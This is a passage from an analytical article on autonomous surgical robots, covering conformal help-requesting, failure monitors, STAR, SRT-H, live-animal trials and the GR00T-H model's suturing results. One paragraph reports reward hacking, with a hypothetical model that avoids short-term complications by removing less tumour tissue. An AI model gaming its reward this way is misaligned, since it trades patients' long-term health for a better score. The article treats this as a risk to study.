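*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

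where the brackets mean rounding up. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If exactly one option remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks a human to choose. The guarantee is that

P(the correct option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε.

For example, a team might have 99 calibration cases of clip placement and want an error rate of at most 5%. Then *k* = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the 95th smallest score is the threshold. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives one clip position a probability of 0.93 and another 0.04, only the first remains and the robot places the clip. If it gives them 0.55 and 0.35, both remain and the robot asks the surgeon. It also asks the surgeon when no option reaches 0.30.

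This works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. At 95 of those positions, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the correct option is kept. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor model leaves more options and so leads to more requests for help.

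Ren and colleagues report that their robots reached the promised success rates while asking for 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared them with. In tasks with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent cases. They therefore treated the whole sequence as one case and scored it by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step. A surgical team using this approach would need a complete recorded sequence for every calibration case.

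### The limits of a 5% error rate

The guarantee is an average over cases like those in the calibration set. Suppose 2% of patients have an unusual duct and the model is confidently wrong about every one of them. The robot could still meet its 5% error target, because these patients add only 2 percentage points to the overall error rate. If a hospital treats a larger share of such patients than the calibration set contained, the guarantee no longer applies.

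The 5% target also covers all clips, including those on which the robot asks for help, so the error rate could be higher when the robot acts alone. If the robot asked for help on 800 of 1,000 clips and acted alone on 200, the target would allow 50 errors. All 50 could be among the 200, which would make the robot wrong a quarter of the time when it acted without asking.

A small calibration set is also a problem because the guarantee is an average over all the sets of 99 cases the team could have collected, and the one it did collect may give a higher error rate. The formula Ren and colleagues use implies that about one in a hundred sets of 99 cases would give a threshold with a true error rate above 11%. They used 400 cases and made the threshold stricter so that the promised rate would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets.

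All of this also assumes that the human answers correctly when asked. A model that gives 0.93 to the wrong structure and 0.04 to the right one will proceed without asking. The method limits how often this happens in familiar kinds of cases, but it can't detect the mistake when it occurs.

A language model choosing between written options also differs greatly from a policy that outputs continuous movements, so surgical researchers have had to find other signs of trouble.

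### A robot that requests a handover on real tissue

*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing the handover that the proposal describes. The team included Alan Kuntz, who co-wrote the proposal. They used the da Vinci Research Kit, a version of the da Vinci that researchers can program, to pull pieces of chicken and beef into a desired shape.

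The team trained five networks on the same data from different random starting points, and each network predicted the next movement. The robot followed the average of the predictions, and the team used the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. The amount of disagreement was a poor predictor of whether the robot would succeed. The change in disagreement after the first movement was a much better predictor, because disagreement tended to fall more sharply at the start of successful runs. The team used 30 trials to set a threshold for this change, and when a new trial violated it, a person took over and finished the task by teleoperation.

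The researchers then ran 40 test trials. Without handover, the robot would have failed in 21 of them (52.5%). With handover based on the position signal, two trials failed (5%). Part of this improvement came from the person's skill, because a run counted as a success if the person rescued it. The robot asked for help in 23 trials. It would have succeeded alone in four of those, or 21.1% of the 19 trials that needed no help.

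The threshold is a compromise between missed failures and needless requests. Adding a signal for rotation cut the missed failures from two to one but raised the needless requests from four to nine. Thompson and colleagues express the goal as minimising

missed failures + P(failure elsewhere | needless request) × needless requests

because a surgeon who answers an unnecessary call isn't watching something else. For a surgeon with one patient the second term may be small. It would grow in the arrangement that Schmidgall and colleagues imagined, with one surgeon supervising several operations at once.

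The policy succeeded in all 20 trials on familiar shapes with good grasping points, but failed in 14 of 15 trials that involved a bad grasp, an unfamiliar shape or a goal requiring several kinds of movement. The thresholds for requesting help did not always carry over to a new task. When the robot worked with one arm while a person controlled the other, the position signal triggered a request in 7 of 10 trials, though only one trial needed it. The rotation signal triggered a request only in that trial.

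The test comes right after the first movement, so it catches runs that are likely to go wrong from the start but would not catch bleeding that begins halfway through. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) describes a system that checks before every action. It measures the spread of an ensemble's predictions and hands control to the surgeon if a statistical test finds the spread unlike that of familiar cases. However, each additional test is another chance of a false alarm.

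### Monitors that learn only from successes

A detector trained on failures needs examples of failure, which are scarce in surgery. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) proposed a monitor for robots in general that instead learns what normal runs look like. It raises an alarm when a run's abnormality exceeds a threshold set by conformal prediction.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, adapted the idea to surgical robots. Their monitor uses a world model, which predicts what the camera should show after a planned series of movements. The monitor takes four recent images and the next four commands. After the robot carries out those commands, the monitor scores how unlikely the resulting image is. The score is high if, for example, a needle stayed on the tissue when it should have risen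 with the gripper.

The threshold comes from 19 successful runs of each task. With a 5% target, the conformal formula gives position 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the alarm sounds when a score exceeds the highest peak in any of the 19 runs. The team then tested the monitor on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. They covered four tasks, two in simulation and two on a physical robot with synthetic tissue. For comparison, they ran several other monitors on the same recordings:

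| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| World model, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| World model, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% |
| How unusual each wrist image looks by itself | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Changes in disagreement among three policies | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| General vision-language model, wrist camera | 17.8% | 16.2% |

The monitor based on disagreement is adapted from Thompson's. It did far worse here than in the original work, perhaps partly because the tasks were different and there were fewer networks. A more basic weakness is that policies with the same training can agree on the wrong movement, and their agreement then looks like confidence. The monitor caught 19 of 20 dropped needles, but it caught 3 of 40 failures when simulated blood covered part of the picture and none of 10 when the camera froze.

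The choice of camera mattered just as much. With the fixed camera, the monitor caught all 40 failures of tissue retraction on the physical robot but only 85 of 240 failures in the simulated tasks, where much of the evidence was a small movement near the instrument tip. A standard da Vinci has an endoscope and no wrist cameras. The endoscope's view is closer than the fixed camera's and wider than the wrist camera's, so neither figure shows how well the monitor would work with it.

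The overall detection rate of 95.6% also somewhat overstates the monitor's performance, because the researchers caused 230 of the 320 failures on purpose, for example by forcing the gripper open. With the wrist camera, the monitor caught 98.7% of these failures but only 87.8% of the 90 that the policy produced by itself.

On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay was 0.44 seconds for a dropped needle and 3.44 seconds for an unfamiliar starting position. Whether a surgeon could take over in the remaining time is a separate question that is hard to answer.

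Huang and colleagues also offer a different guarantee from Ren and colleagues, whose rule limits how often the correct option is missing. Huang's guarantee limits how often the alarm sounds in a successful run, but not how many failures the monitor misses, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The detection rates come only from the test, so they apply to the 20 kinds of failure the team included.

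The same applies to *OGAM* (2026), a monitor for general-purpose VLAs that compares each run with a successful one of the same kind. Its target is also a false stop in 5% of successful runs, and it responds to a deviation only if it lasts through a three-second window. This avoids stopping the robot over a brief wobble, but in surgery three seconds could be enough for a serious injury.

Safety methods of this kind are still unusual. Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies, and fewer than 3% of the applied ones reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or an evaluation aligned with regulation.

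### Looking again before asking

When a robot becomes uncertain, new pictures are sometimes enough for it to continue without a surgeon's help. The VLA that Su and colleagues tested generates each chunk of movements from random noise, so they had it generate two chunks from almost identical noise. If the two paths stay close together, the robot executes most of the chunk. Where they start to diverge, it stops early, takes new pictures and plans again.

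With this check, the robot completed a sequence of needle movements in 12 of 20 trials, against 11 without it. In the tissue sequence, which ended with cutting, success rose from 11 to 16 of 20. Some of this gain seems to come from looking more often. In a separate comparison of the cutting step, the robot succeeded in 7 of 10 runs with the check and in 6 with a fixed limit of 15 movements.

This could reduce unnecessary handovers, but it can't replace handovers altogether. Eight of the 20 needle sequences still failed, and the system had no rule for calling a human. The researchers chose the divergence limits without a conformal guarantee and left calibrating them to future work. Two paths from the same model can also agree and both be wrong, like the policies in Huang's comparison.

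### Learning from patient outcomes

Handover can at best keep the robot from doing worse than a surgeon, but Schmidgall and colleagues wanted it eventually to do better than the surgeons it had copied. They pointed out that the model could use the new data a robot collects in every operation to get better at predicting what happens next. Better predictions don't necessarily make surgery better, so the model also needs feedback, and they suggested using patients' short-term and long-term outcomes.

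This would supply the reward that conservative Q-learning needs, and the model could learn from records of past operations. It would also measure what patients care about, unlike similarity to a surgeon's hand movements.

Outcomes are a very noisy signal, however. A patient's recovery depends on age, disease, anaesthesia and nursing as well as on the operation. A leak may appear days later and a cancer may return after years, by which time the hospital may have replaced the model. Each operation also gives only one result for thousands of movements, so if a patient has a bile leak, no one can tell from the record whether a clip, a burn from a hot instrument or poor healing caused it.

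Serious complications are also rare, so learning from them takes many patients. Suppose the complication rate is 5% and a new version of the model would lower it to 4%. A trial with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level would need about 6,700 operations with each version to detect the difference. It would show only which version was better, not which movements made it better.

Shahid and colleagues also describe reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well that defeats the clinical purpose. For example, a model rewarded for avoiding complications within 30 days might learn to remove less tissue around a tumour. This would raise its score by reducing bleeding, but the harm from any cancer left behind would appear only years later.

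Handover distorts the signal further. If the robot passes difficult cases to the surgeon, it will finish only the easier ones alone, and its results will overstate its skill. When the surgeon takes over and the patient does badly, the cause may be the robot's last movement, a late alarm or the surgeon's repair. A training system would need a record of who controlled the instruments at every moment, and someone would still have to judge what caused the harm.

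## SRT-H and the experiments on pigs

Krieger's group at Johns Hopkins kept a partial record of this kind when it tested STAR on live pigs, by counting the stitches that a person had to correct. The group later built SRT-H, which uses learned policies to clip and cut the duct and artery of a gallbladder. In its main test, SRT-H succeeded on all eight gallbladders, but they were outside the body, and STAR had needed correcting about twice as often in live pigs as on the bench.

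### How STAR sutured bowel

STAR sews an anastomosis, a join between two cut ends of bowel. The 2016 version did this in pigs during open surgery, with the bowel outside the body and held still. According to the review *Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery*, this version was more efficient and consistent than surgeons using keyhole instruments or a robot. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*, another review, also reports that STAR outperformed surgeons but notes that the setting was carefully controlled.

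The later version worked inside the abdomen, where the bowel moves with every breath. To prepare each pig, a surgeon cut the bowel, hung the two ends from the abdominal wall with temporary stitches, and placed fluorescent markers on the corners (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021, *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery*).

A small neural network then followed the markers and detected the pauses between breaths. During a pause, the cameras built a three-dimensional model of the tissue, and conventional software planned a row of stitches 3 mm apart and checked whether the tool would hit anything. Once the operator approved a plan, the robot placed a stitch, waited for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulled the stitch tight. It then took a new picture. If any marker had moved more than 3 mm, the software advised the operator to make a new plan.

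STAR's neural network determined when the robot moved, while rules written by engineers determined where each stitch went. STAR is therefore a poor guide to how a VLA would behave, though it does help show how much harder live tissue is to operate on.

Saeidi and colleagues gave STAR less freedom in live pigs than on synthetic bowel. In the pigs, the operator had fewer plans to choose from and also had to fine-tune the robot's starting position and approve the firing of the needle. They put STAR at level 3 on the 2017 scale, which fits the synthetic-bowel tests better than the operations on pigs.

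Even so, 29 of the 86 stitches in the four pigs needed a manual adjustment. The average adjustment was 3.9 mm and the largest 8.2 mm, both larger than the planned distance between neighbouring stitches. The team followed the animals for a week and found no clear difference in healing between them and a pig that a surgeon had sutured by hand.

| Test | Corrections per stitch | Minutes per join |
|---|---|---|
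| STAR, synthetic bowel (5 joins) | 0.17 | 55 |
| Surgeons with hand-held instruments, synthetic bowel (4) | 1.03 | 51 |
| Surgeons with a da Vinci, synthetic bowel (4) | 0.44 | 32 |
| STAR, live pigs (4) | 0.34 | 62 |
| Surgeon with hand-held instruments, live pig (1) | 0.43 | 26 |

Krieger's claim that STAR did significantly better than humans rests on tests in synthetic bowel, where STAR needed fewer corrections and spaced its stitches more evenly. The live-pig experiment had only one comparison animal. In that animal, the surgeon repositioned the needle for 9 of 21 stitches, a rate close enough to STAR's that chance could easily explain the difference.

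The corrections aren't quite comparable either. For the surgeons, a correction meant putting the needle in, pulling it straight out and trying again. For STAR, it meant that a person, who had to watch every stitch, noticed a badly placed needle and moved the robot. Supervision took about ten minutes of each live operation, and planning another eight or nine.

In the pig experiments, the operator checked whether both layers of bowel were in the tool's jaws before the needle fired. Saeidi and colleagues wanted to add a sensor that would make this check.

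### One policy instructs another

SRT-H, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, needs neither the markers nor a stitch-by-stitch plan. Kim, Chen and colleagues published the system in *Science Robotics* in July 2025. A high-level policy chooses the next step and expresses it in words, and a low-level policy turns the words into motion.

The task comes from cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder, which American surgeons perform about 700,000 times a year. The surgeon has to close and cut two tubes, the cystic duct and the cystic artery, without letting fluid escape. *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot*, a reposted news article, reports that the surgeon puts three clips on the duct and cuts it, then does much the same to the artery. Kim's team divided this into 17 subtasks. One grasp of the gallbladder, six clips and two cuts make nine actions, and withdrawing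 the instrument after each clip and cut would bring the total to 17.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a technical summary, describes how the two policies work together:

1. Every three seconds, the high-level policy receives the five most recent endoscope images.
2. It produces an instruction for the next step, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also produces a correction flag, which is either on or off, and a corrective instruction such as "move right arm to the right", which it picks from 18 kinds of movement.
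3. If the flag is off, the instruction for the next step goes to the low-level policy. If the flag is on, the corrective instruction goes there instead.
4. The low-level policy combines that instruction with pictures from the endoscope and from two cameras on the robot's wrists, and generates about two seconds of movement.
5. The arms carry out part of that movement before the low-level policy runs again. They go through about 30 time steps when grasping but only about 20 when clipping or cutting, so the robot looks again sooner during the riskier actions.

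This design partly solves a problem with the basic VLA loop, which gives the surgeon nothing to read before the instrument moves. With SRT-H, a surgeon can object if they see "place second clip on left tube" when only one clip is needed. The robot can also follow spoken commands, such as "grab the gallbladder head" (Healthcare in Europe, *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*).

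However, the instruction doesn't specify where on the tube to place the clip, so it could lead to a clip in the middle of the cystic duct or one dangerously close to the main bile duct. "Left tube" also identifies the structure by its position in the image, so the instruction is right only if the tube on the left is the one to clip. Identifying the correct tube is one of the hardest parts of the operation in a person with inflamed or unusual anatomy.

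### Training on deliberate mistakes

The training data came from 34 gallbladders taken from dead pigs. A trained research assistant performed the procedure repeatedly with a da Vinci robot, producing about 17 hours of recordings. Annotators divided these into short labelled sequences. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports roughly 16,000 sequences, while the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), gives about 18,000 demonstrations.

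In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then recovered and finished the step. These demonstrations help make up for the shortage of failures in most surgical recordings. The team kept ordinary and recovery demonstrations in separate folders and set the correction flag to "off" for ordinary demonstrations and "on" for recoveries.

The high-level policy therefore learns to raise the flag in situations that resemble the recovery recordings. That works for a missed grasp, since the operator recorded many of those, but the policy may not flag a kind of failure that nobody staged. It would then probably keep issuing the instruction for the next step.

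The project page shows three corrections during operation. In one, the grasper misses the gallbladder, and in another, the clip applier overshoots the tube. In the most serious, the clip applier reaches around both tubes before a corrective instruction moves it back so that it clips only one. All three corrections came before anything irreversible happened. A corrective instruction could not have undone a clip closed across both tubes or a cut through the wrong one.

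The high-level policy predicted the correct next step 97% of the time and set the correction flag correctly 95% of the time, but it predicted the correct corrective movement only 70% of the time. SRT-H could still finish every run, probably because it gets another chance three seconds later and many wrong movements do no damage. A slightly wrong sideways movement is harmless in open space but riskier when the jaws are around an artery.

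To find out which parts of the design mattered, the team ran ablations, experiments that remove one component and repeat the test. There were four versions:

- one without corrective instructions, so that the high-level policy could only name the next step
- one without the wrist cameras
- one without a further round of training, in which the high-level policy learned from corrections to its instructions
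- one without the hierarchy, so that a single policy went from images to movement

The team compared success, duration and recovery from poor positions, and concluded that the hierarchy made the robot better at recovering. For hospitals, the most interesting comparison is with the version without wrist cameras, because a standard da Vinci has none. A hospital would have to add them and keep them clean and working inside a patient, or accept whatever performance the robot has without them. This limits the advantage that *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* claims for SRT-H, which is that it needs no special fixtures and runs on the da Vinci, a robot thousands of hospitals already own.

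### Eight successes in eight gallbladders

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders that were not in the training data, and it completed all 17 subtasks on each. They summarise this as a 100% success rate "operating fully autonomously without human intervention".

Eight runs are too few to estimate a success rate with any precision. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is *p*⁸. With a rate of 90%, the robot would still get a perfect score 43% of the time. The exact 95% confidence interval starts at the rate for which a perfect score would be a 2.5% fluke:

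*p*⁸ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.63

The interval therefore runs from 63% to 100%. SRT-H may be very reliable, but the test results are also consistent with a failure rate of one run in three.

Treating the robot's 136 completed subtasks as a larger sample doesn't strengthen the claim about complete runs, even if one assumes that the subtasks are independent. The same calculation gives a success rate of at least 97.3% for each subtask, but a full run needs 17 of them in a row, and 0.973 to the power of 17 is again about 63%.

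The robot operated "without human intervention" in the sense that nobody took over the controls. It paused automatically so that people could load new clips and swap the clip applier for the cutter. Three clips and a cut on each tube require at least three such swaps. This is a fair division of labour, since a nurse or assistant does the same for a human surgeon, but it means a hospital couldn't leave the robot alone with a patient.

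SRT-H also performed only part of the operation, clipping and cutting the duct and the artery. Removing a gallbladder includes finding and exposing both beforehand, then separating the gallbladder from the liver. Kim's experiment mostly tested how neatly SRT-H clipped and cut, which a surgeon can do well even after mistaking the main bile duct for the cystic duct.

Tissue from a dead animal also hides some mistakes. A nicked artery doesn't bleed, and a burn or a tear has no time to cause a leak. A run can therefore count as a success even if the same movements would have injured a living animal. The team tested the policy with red dye that imitated blood, which was not in its training data, and reports that it still performed well. This is a useful test of whether the policy can cope with a change in colour, but real bleeding keeps filling the view until someone stops it.

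The team compared SRT-H with one expert surgeon in a preliminary test. SRT-H moved its instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance, but took nearly 41% longer. They modified the instruments to mimic clipping and cutting without doing either, so that SRT-H and the surgeon could work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore could not measure whether the clips would have held.

Kim's experiment supports the claim that learned policies can complete a long sequence of delicate steps on pig tissue that varies between animals, and can correct some of their own errors. This is a real advance on STAR, but it does not support Krieger's broader comparison of SRT-H to teaching a robot "to navigate any road, in any condition".

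### How many operations would show that it is safe?

Testing a robot's safety takes a larger sample than testing its success rate, because serious injuries are rare. In gallbladder removal, surgeons most fear damage to the main bile duct. The rate usually quoted for keyhole operations is a few per thousand, so a robot would have to show a rate below about 0.3% to be at least roughly comparable.

Suppose the robot performs *n* operations without a serious injury. If its true injury rate is *r*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 0.3% or more with 95% confidence, that chance must be no higher than 5%:

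(1 − 0.003)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 1,000

By the same calculation, eight operations without an injury rule out only injury rates above 31%, so they are too few to show that the system is safe enough for clinical use.

A thousand operations is also close to the minimum. If one injury occurs, the team needs about 1,580 operations to support the same claim. A robot with a true injury rate of 0.1%, a third of the limit, would have only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury. To have a good chance of proving that it is safe, its makers would have to plan for several thousand operations.

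A laboratory could in principle run a thousand tests on pig gallbladders, but these would provide little evidence about bleeding, inflammation or human anatomy. Researchers are unlikely to operate on a thousand live pigs, so most of this evidence would have to come from patients, with a surgeon watching. The surgeon would prevent some injuries, so the trial would measure how well the robot and surgeon perform together. This may be the right thing to measure if hospitals will always use them together, but it would not justify having one surgeon watch two patients at once.

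Corrections and near misses happen more often than injuries, so researchers can learn from them faster. Saeidi and colleagues needed only four pigs to find that about a third of STAR's stitches required adjustment. A trial that reported every time a surgeon intervened, and what would probably have happened otherwise, could detect a bad policy long before there were enough injuries for a useful statistical analysis. Such a trial would be less able to show that a good policy is safe, because nobody knows exactly how many near misses correspond to one injury.

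### From the bench to live animals

STAR is the best available example of what changes between synthetic tissue and a living body, because the same team tested it on both synthetic and live bowel. The share of stitches that needed no correction fell from 83% on synthetic bowel to 66% on live bowel. The breathing detector was about 90% accurate in both settings. Most of the problems were mechanical. The best places for the instruments to enter varied with the size of the pig, gas leaked from the abdomen, swollen tissue didn't fit into the tool's jaws, and the tool flexed where it passed through the abdominal wall. Training a policy only on tissue on a table would not expose it to most of these problems.

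*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Long and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning in a simulator and then used them in a live animal. The robot pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and placed clips. These are assistive tasks, and the robot did not use electrosurgery, which heats and divides tissue with an electric current. The study still suggests that some skills learned in simulation can transfer to a living body.

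Yee and colleagues went further by letting a learned policy cut. Their September 2026 preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, reports removing the appendix from live rabbits. A surgeon gave the demonstrations with ordinary hand-held instruments. A small device on each shaft recorded the instrument's angle, its depth and whether its jaws were open. Most keyhole surgery still uses such instruments, so this method could provide much more training data than teleoperation does.

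The team trained a policy on 849 demonstrations from four live rabbits and tested it on four others, using two general-purpose robot arms. The policy completed the appendectomy in three of the four test rabbits. The exact 95% confidence interval for that success rate is 19% to 99%, which is too wide for the rate to mean much. How the system worked and what failed are more informative.

A surgeon had to specify the phase of the operation for the policy: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut, or cutting. The researchers had built a vision model to recognise the phase automatically, but it stopped working properly with the endoscope they used for the live tests. SRT-H's high-level policy does much the same job and also depends on endoscope images. Kim's results don't show whether it would work with a different camera.

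The policy also couldn't switch on the current by itself. Its request had to exceed a threshold twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument had to be closed, and the electrosurgery had to be armed. A person also held an interlock that could block the current. An engineer can check these simple rules one by one, so they are a sensible complement to a learned policy. However, they can't confirm that the jaws are closed on the appendix.

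The policy's training data included very little actual cutting. In each demonstration animal, the surgeon rehearsed the cut several times with the current off, then divided the appendix once. At most four of the 849 demonstrations therefore show the surgeon dividing living tissue. The rest taught the policy where to put the instrument and when to request current, but not what happens to tissue as it burns or what to do if it bleeds.

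Before their live tests, Yee and colleagues recorded 533 demonstrations on rabbit cadavers. Training a policy on these before training it on live animals did not change a single decision in the live tests. This is one team's result with one procedure, and the cadaver recordings came from an older version of the device. But it suggests that ex vivo data, the only kind SRT-H learned from, may be less useful than their volume implies.

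The cadaver work helped the team choose a design. They compared 31 versions of the policy in a simulator, and the versions that best matched the recordings tended to behave less safely when they controlled the robot. Nelson and colleagues had found a similar problem with suturing.

In some live-animal experiments, only the camera is autonomous. In *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026), a robot arm kept the instruments in view during a test on a pig while a surgeon picked up gauze by hand. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports automated camera control throughout complete soft-tissue operations in vivo, with a better view and a lower workload than with a human assistant. A badly aimed camera can contribute to an injury but doesn't cut tissue, so these systems may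 well reach hospitals sooner than policies that hold the instruments. Their results shouldn't count as evidence about those policies.

### A company's pig and a remote-controlled humanoid

Shanghai MicroPort MedBot, a Chinese manufacturer of surgical robots, has made the boldest claim about a live animal. It announced that on 24 December 2025 its Toumai robot operated on the bile ducts of a pig weighing about 30 kg. Al-Ahed News' *بالذكاء الاصطناعي.. روبوت صيني يجري عملية جراحية معقّدة دون تدخل بشري*, an Arabic report that relays coverage in the South China Morning Post, says that, according to the company, an AI model called Neuron controlled the main steps, including closing and cutting the bile duct. The company trained the 3-billion-parameter model on 23,000 surgical videos.

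According to MedBot, the robot got 88% of the steps right at the first attempt and corrected the rest as it went along. This figure is hard to interpret without the number of steps, since it could mean 15 out of 17 or 88 out of 100. The types of error also matter, because a missed grasp and a clip on the wrong duct are very different errors. Surgeons supervised throughout and could intervene at any moment. The account doesn't explain how the company decided that a step had gone well, or what happened to the pig afterwards.

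MedBot's claim is plausible because SRT-H had already clipped and cut similar structures outside the body, and Yee's policy later cut tissue in living rabbits. But the claim describes one animal, and MedBot, which sells the robot, chose what to announce. Saeidi's results are more useful because they include the stitches that went wrong and the comparison pig that a surgeon sutured in less than half the time. MedBot cautioned that its experiment was not direct evidence of safety or effectiveness in humans.

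This experiment is separate from the European Union's clearance of a MedBot robot, which Chen (2026) reported in June 2026 in *Milestones for China’s medical AI as robot wins EU nod*. The cleared robot is teleoperated, so the clearance doesn't show that European regulators have accepted an AI model that moves the instruments.

A month later, researchers at the University of California San Diego attracted far more attention when they used a pair of humanoid robots to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. The robots were Unitree G1s, a general-purpose Chinese model. Surgeons controlled them remotely (Shi, 2026, *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery*), although headlines about humanoids performing surgery suggested a leap in autonomy. *US research team uses Unitree G1 humanoid robot to perform surgery* (Li, 2026) also describes a teleoperated system, which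 the team reported in *Nature*.

The surgeon sat at a console with hand controllers, a headset and a foot pedal, while the robot held ordinary keyhole instruments in custom adapters. The robot's appeal is mostly its low cost and small size. The Brighter Side's *Surgical First* reports that it weighs about 60 pounds, compared with 1,800 for some conventional surgical systems. The operations exposed serious limits, including control delays, overheating and repeated pauses to recalibrate. In laboratory tests, the instrument strayed by an average of 1.3 mm when following a straight line and 10.4 mm when following a circle.

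A cheap humanoid could eventually give researchers another machine on which to run a learned policy. But an error of a centimetre is enough to put a clip on the wrong structure, whether a person or a policy controls the robot. The San Diego team completed two whole gallbladder removals in living animals, which SRT-H has not done, but the team's robot made none of the surgical decisions.

### Has a learned policy operated on a patient?

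None of these experiments involved a patient. After the pig operation, MedBot said that its autonomous system had not entered human trials and was not approved for autonomous surgery on people. Shahid and colleagues also found no autonomous operation on a person, but their review covered reinforcement learning, so it might not have included a policy trained by imitation, like SRT-H.

The wider literature suggests that the field is still at the stage of animal experiments. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a 2026 review, still calls STAR the most advanced preclinical example of surgical autonomy, based on results in four pigs. Those pigs recovered from the anaesthetic and lived for a week with the robot's stitches in their bowels, which could not be tested with the gallbladders used for SRT-H. One could still argue that SRT-H or the rabbit experiment has overtaken STAR,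 since both used policies that learned the movements themselves.

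## GR00T-H: an open surgical foundation model and its test results

SRT-H learned one part of one operation on one type of robot. In April 2026, the chip company NVIDIA, Krieger's group and dozens of other institutions presented GR00T-H, a VLA trained on data from many robots and procedures. It is probably the closest model yet to the general surgical model that Schmidgall and colleagues proposed, although it has no rule for asking for help. In its main test, GR00T-H completed 5 of 20 sutures on a silicone pad, while three rival policies completed none.

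### 780 hours of recordings

The training data came from Open-H-Embodiment, or Open-H, the dataset that Nelson and colleagues built because general-purpose models had done badly at suturing. More than 50 institutions contributed 119 sets of recordings, which total 780 hours and cover 20 robot platforms. The recordings pair video with a record of how the robot moved. The largest earlier public dataset from a single surgical robot held about 20 hours.

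About 64% of the hours come from operations on patients, mostly hernia repairs and removals of the gallbladder, prostate or uterus. Of these 499 hours, 489 come from one robot, the Versius, made by the British company CMR Surgical, so the dataset is less varied than its 20 platforms suggest. Silicone pads and other bench models account for another 119 hours, tissue outside the body for 75, and live animals for 3.

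Labels could supply some of the context that a single image of an operation lacks. The team hand-labelled the phases in about 25 hours of gallbladder removals and hysterectomies, and used software to label about 200 hours. In tests, the software identified the correct phase about 65% of the time for gallbladder removals and 75% for hysterectomies.

### How GR00T-H learned

The training had three stages:

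1. NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.6, a VLA with 3 billion parameters, learned to handle objects from a large mixture of real and synthetic robot data, with little connection to surgery.
2. The team continued training the whole model on 601 hours of real surgical tasks from Open-H, leaving out ultrasound, flexible endoscopy and simulation. This took 32 processors about a day and a half. The result is GR00T-H.
3. For each test, the team trained a copy of GR00T-H further on demonstrations of that particular task, adjusting only the part that produces movements. For suturing, this meant about six hours of demonstrations.

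Researchers use GR00T-H as a starting point for specialized models, which they make in the third stage, called fine-tuning. No single set of weights therefore passed all the tests below.

In the second stage, the team limited the Versius recordings to about a fifth of the training examples so that one robot would not dominate. As a result, at most about a quarter of GR00T-H's training examples came from operations on patients, even though such operations make up most of the dataset. More than a third came from da Vinci research robots at Johns Hopkins, which also ran the suturing tests.

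### Five sutures in twenty attempts

In the SutureBot benchmark, a robot must pick up a needle, pass it from one gripper to the other, drive it through the edges of an artificial wound (the throw), pull it out and tie a knot. Nobody resets the scene between steps, so a run ends at the first failure.

GR00T-H picked up and passed the needle in all 20 runs, completed the throw in 12, and finished a knot in 5. GR00T-N1.6, the general model it started from, passed the needle in 16 runs and completed the throw in 4. ACT, which learned from the suturing demonstrations alone, also completed the throw in 4 runs. The third comparison model, LingBot-VA, predicts what the camera will show and works out movements to match. It passed the needle in 12 runs and completed the throw in 1.

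The comparison was mostly fair. For each arrangement of robot, pad and needle, GR00T-H, GR00T-N1.6 and ACT each made one attempt before anyone changed the set-up. But LingBot-VA was tested in a separate session and had learned from only 50 hours of surgical recordings, so its result is weak evidence about whether predicting video is a good approach.

GR00T-H had some advantages over the other models. Its surgical training had already included the SutureBot demonstrations, which were used again in fine-tuning. The team also chose between versions of GR00T-H using a simulator trained on SutureBot data, and the other models may have been tuned less. Worn instruments and replacement cameras hurt ACT's performance, although a hospital would want a policy that works under those conditions.

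Twenty runs is also a small sample, so the exact 95% confidence interval for GR00T-H's success rate is wide, from 9% to 49%. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives p ≈ 0.047 for five successes against none, and correcting for comparisons with three other models raises this to about 0.14. The evidence for GR00T-H's lead at the throw, with 12 runs against 4, is stronger. The surgical data probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

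Other tests support the same conclusion. The team split suturing into three tasks, reset the scene before each, and compared policies given two or six hours of demonstrations. With two hours, GR00T-H and ACT both averaged about 47% and GR00T-N1.6 about 20%. With six hours, GR00T-H rose to 73%, ACT to 50% and GR00T-N1.6 to 37%. GR00T-H also beat GR00T-N1.6 on two other makes of robot, including one with only 22 minutes of demonstrations.

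### A wound it had not seen

Nelson and colleagues then changed the shape of the wound and replaced the endoscope's light with external lamps. The table compares the results after these changes with those from the familiar set-up.

| Policy | Complete sutures, familiar wound | Average of three tasks, familiar wound | Average of three tasks, new wound and lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
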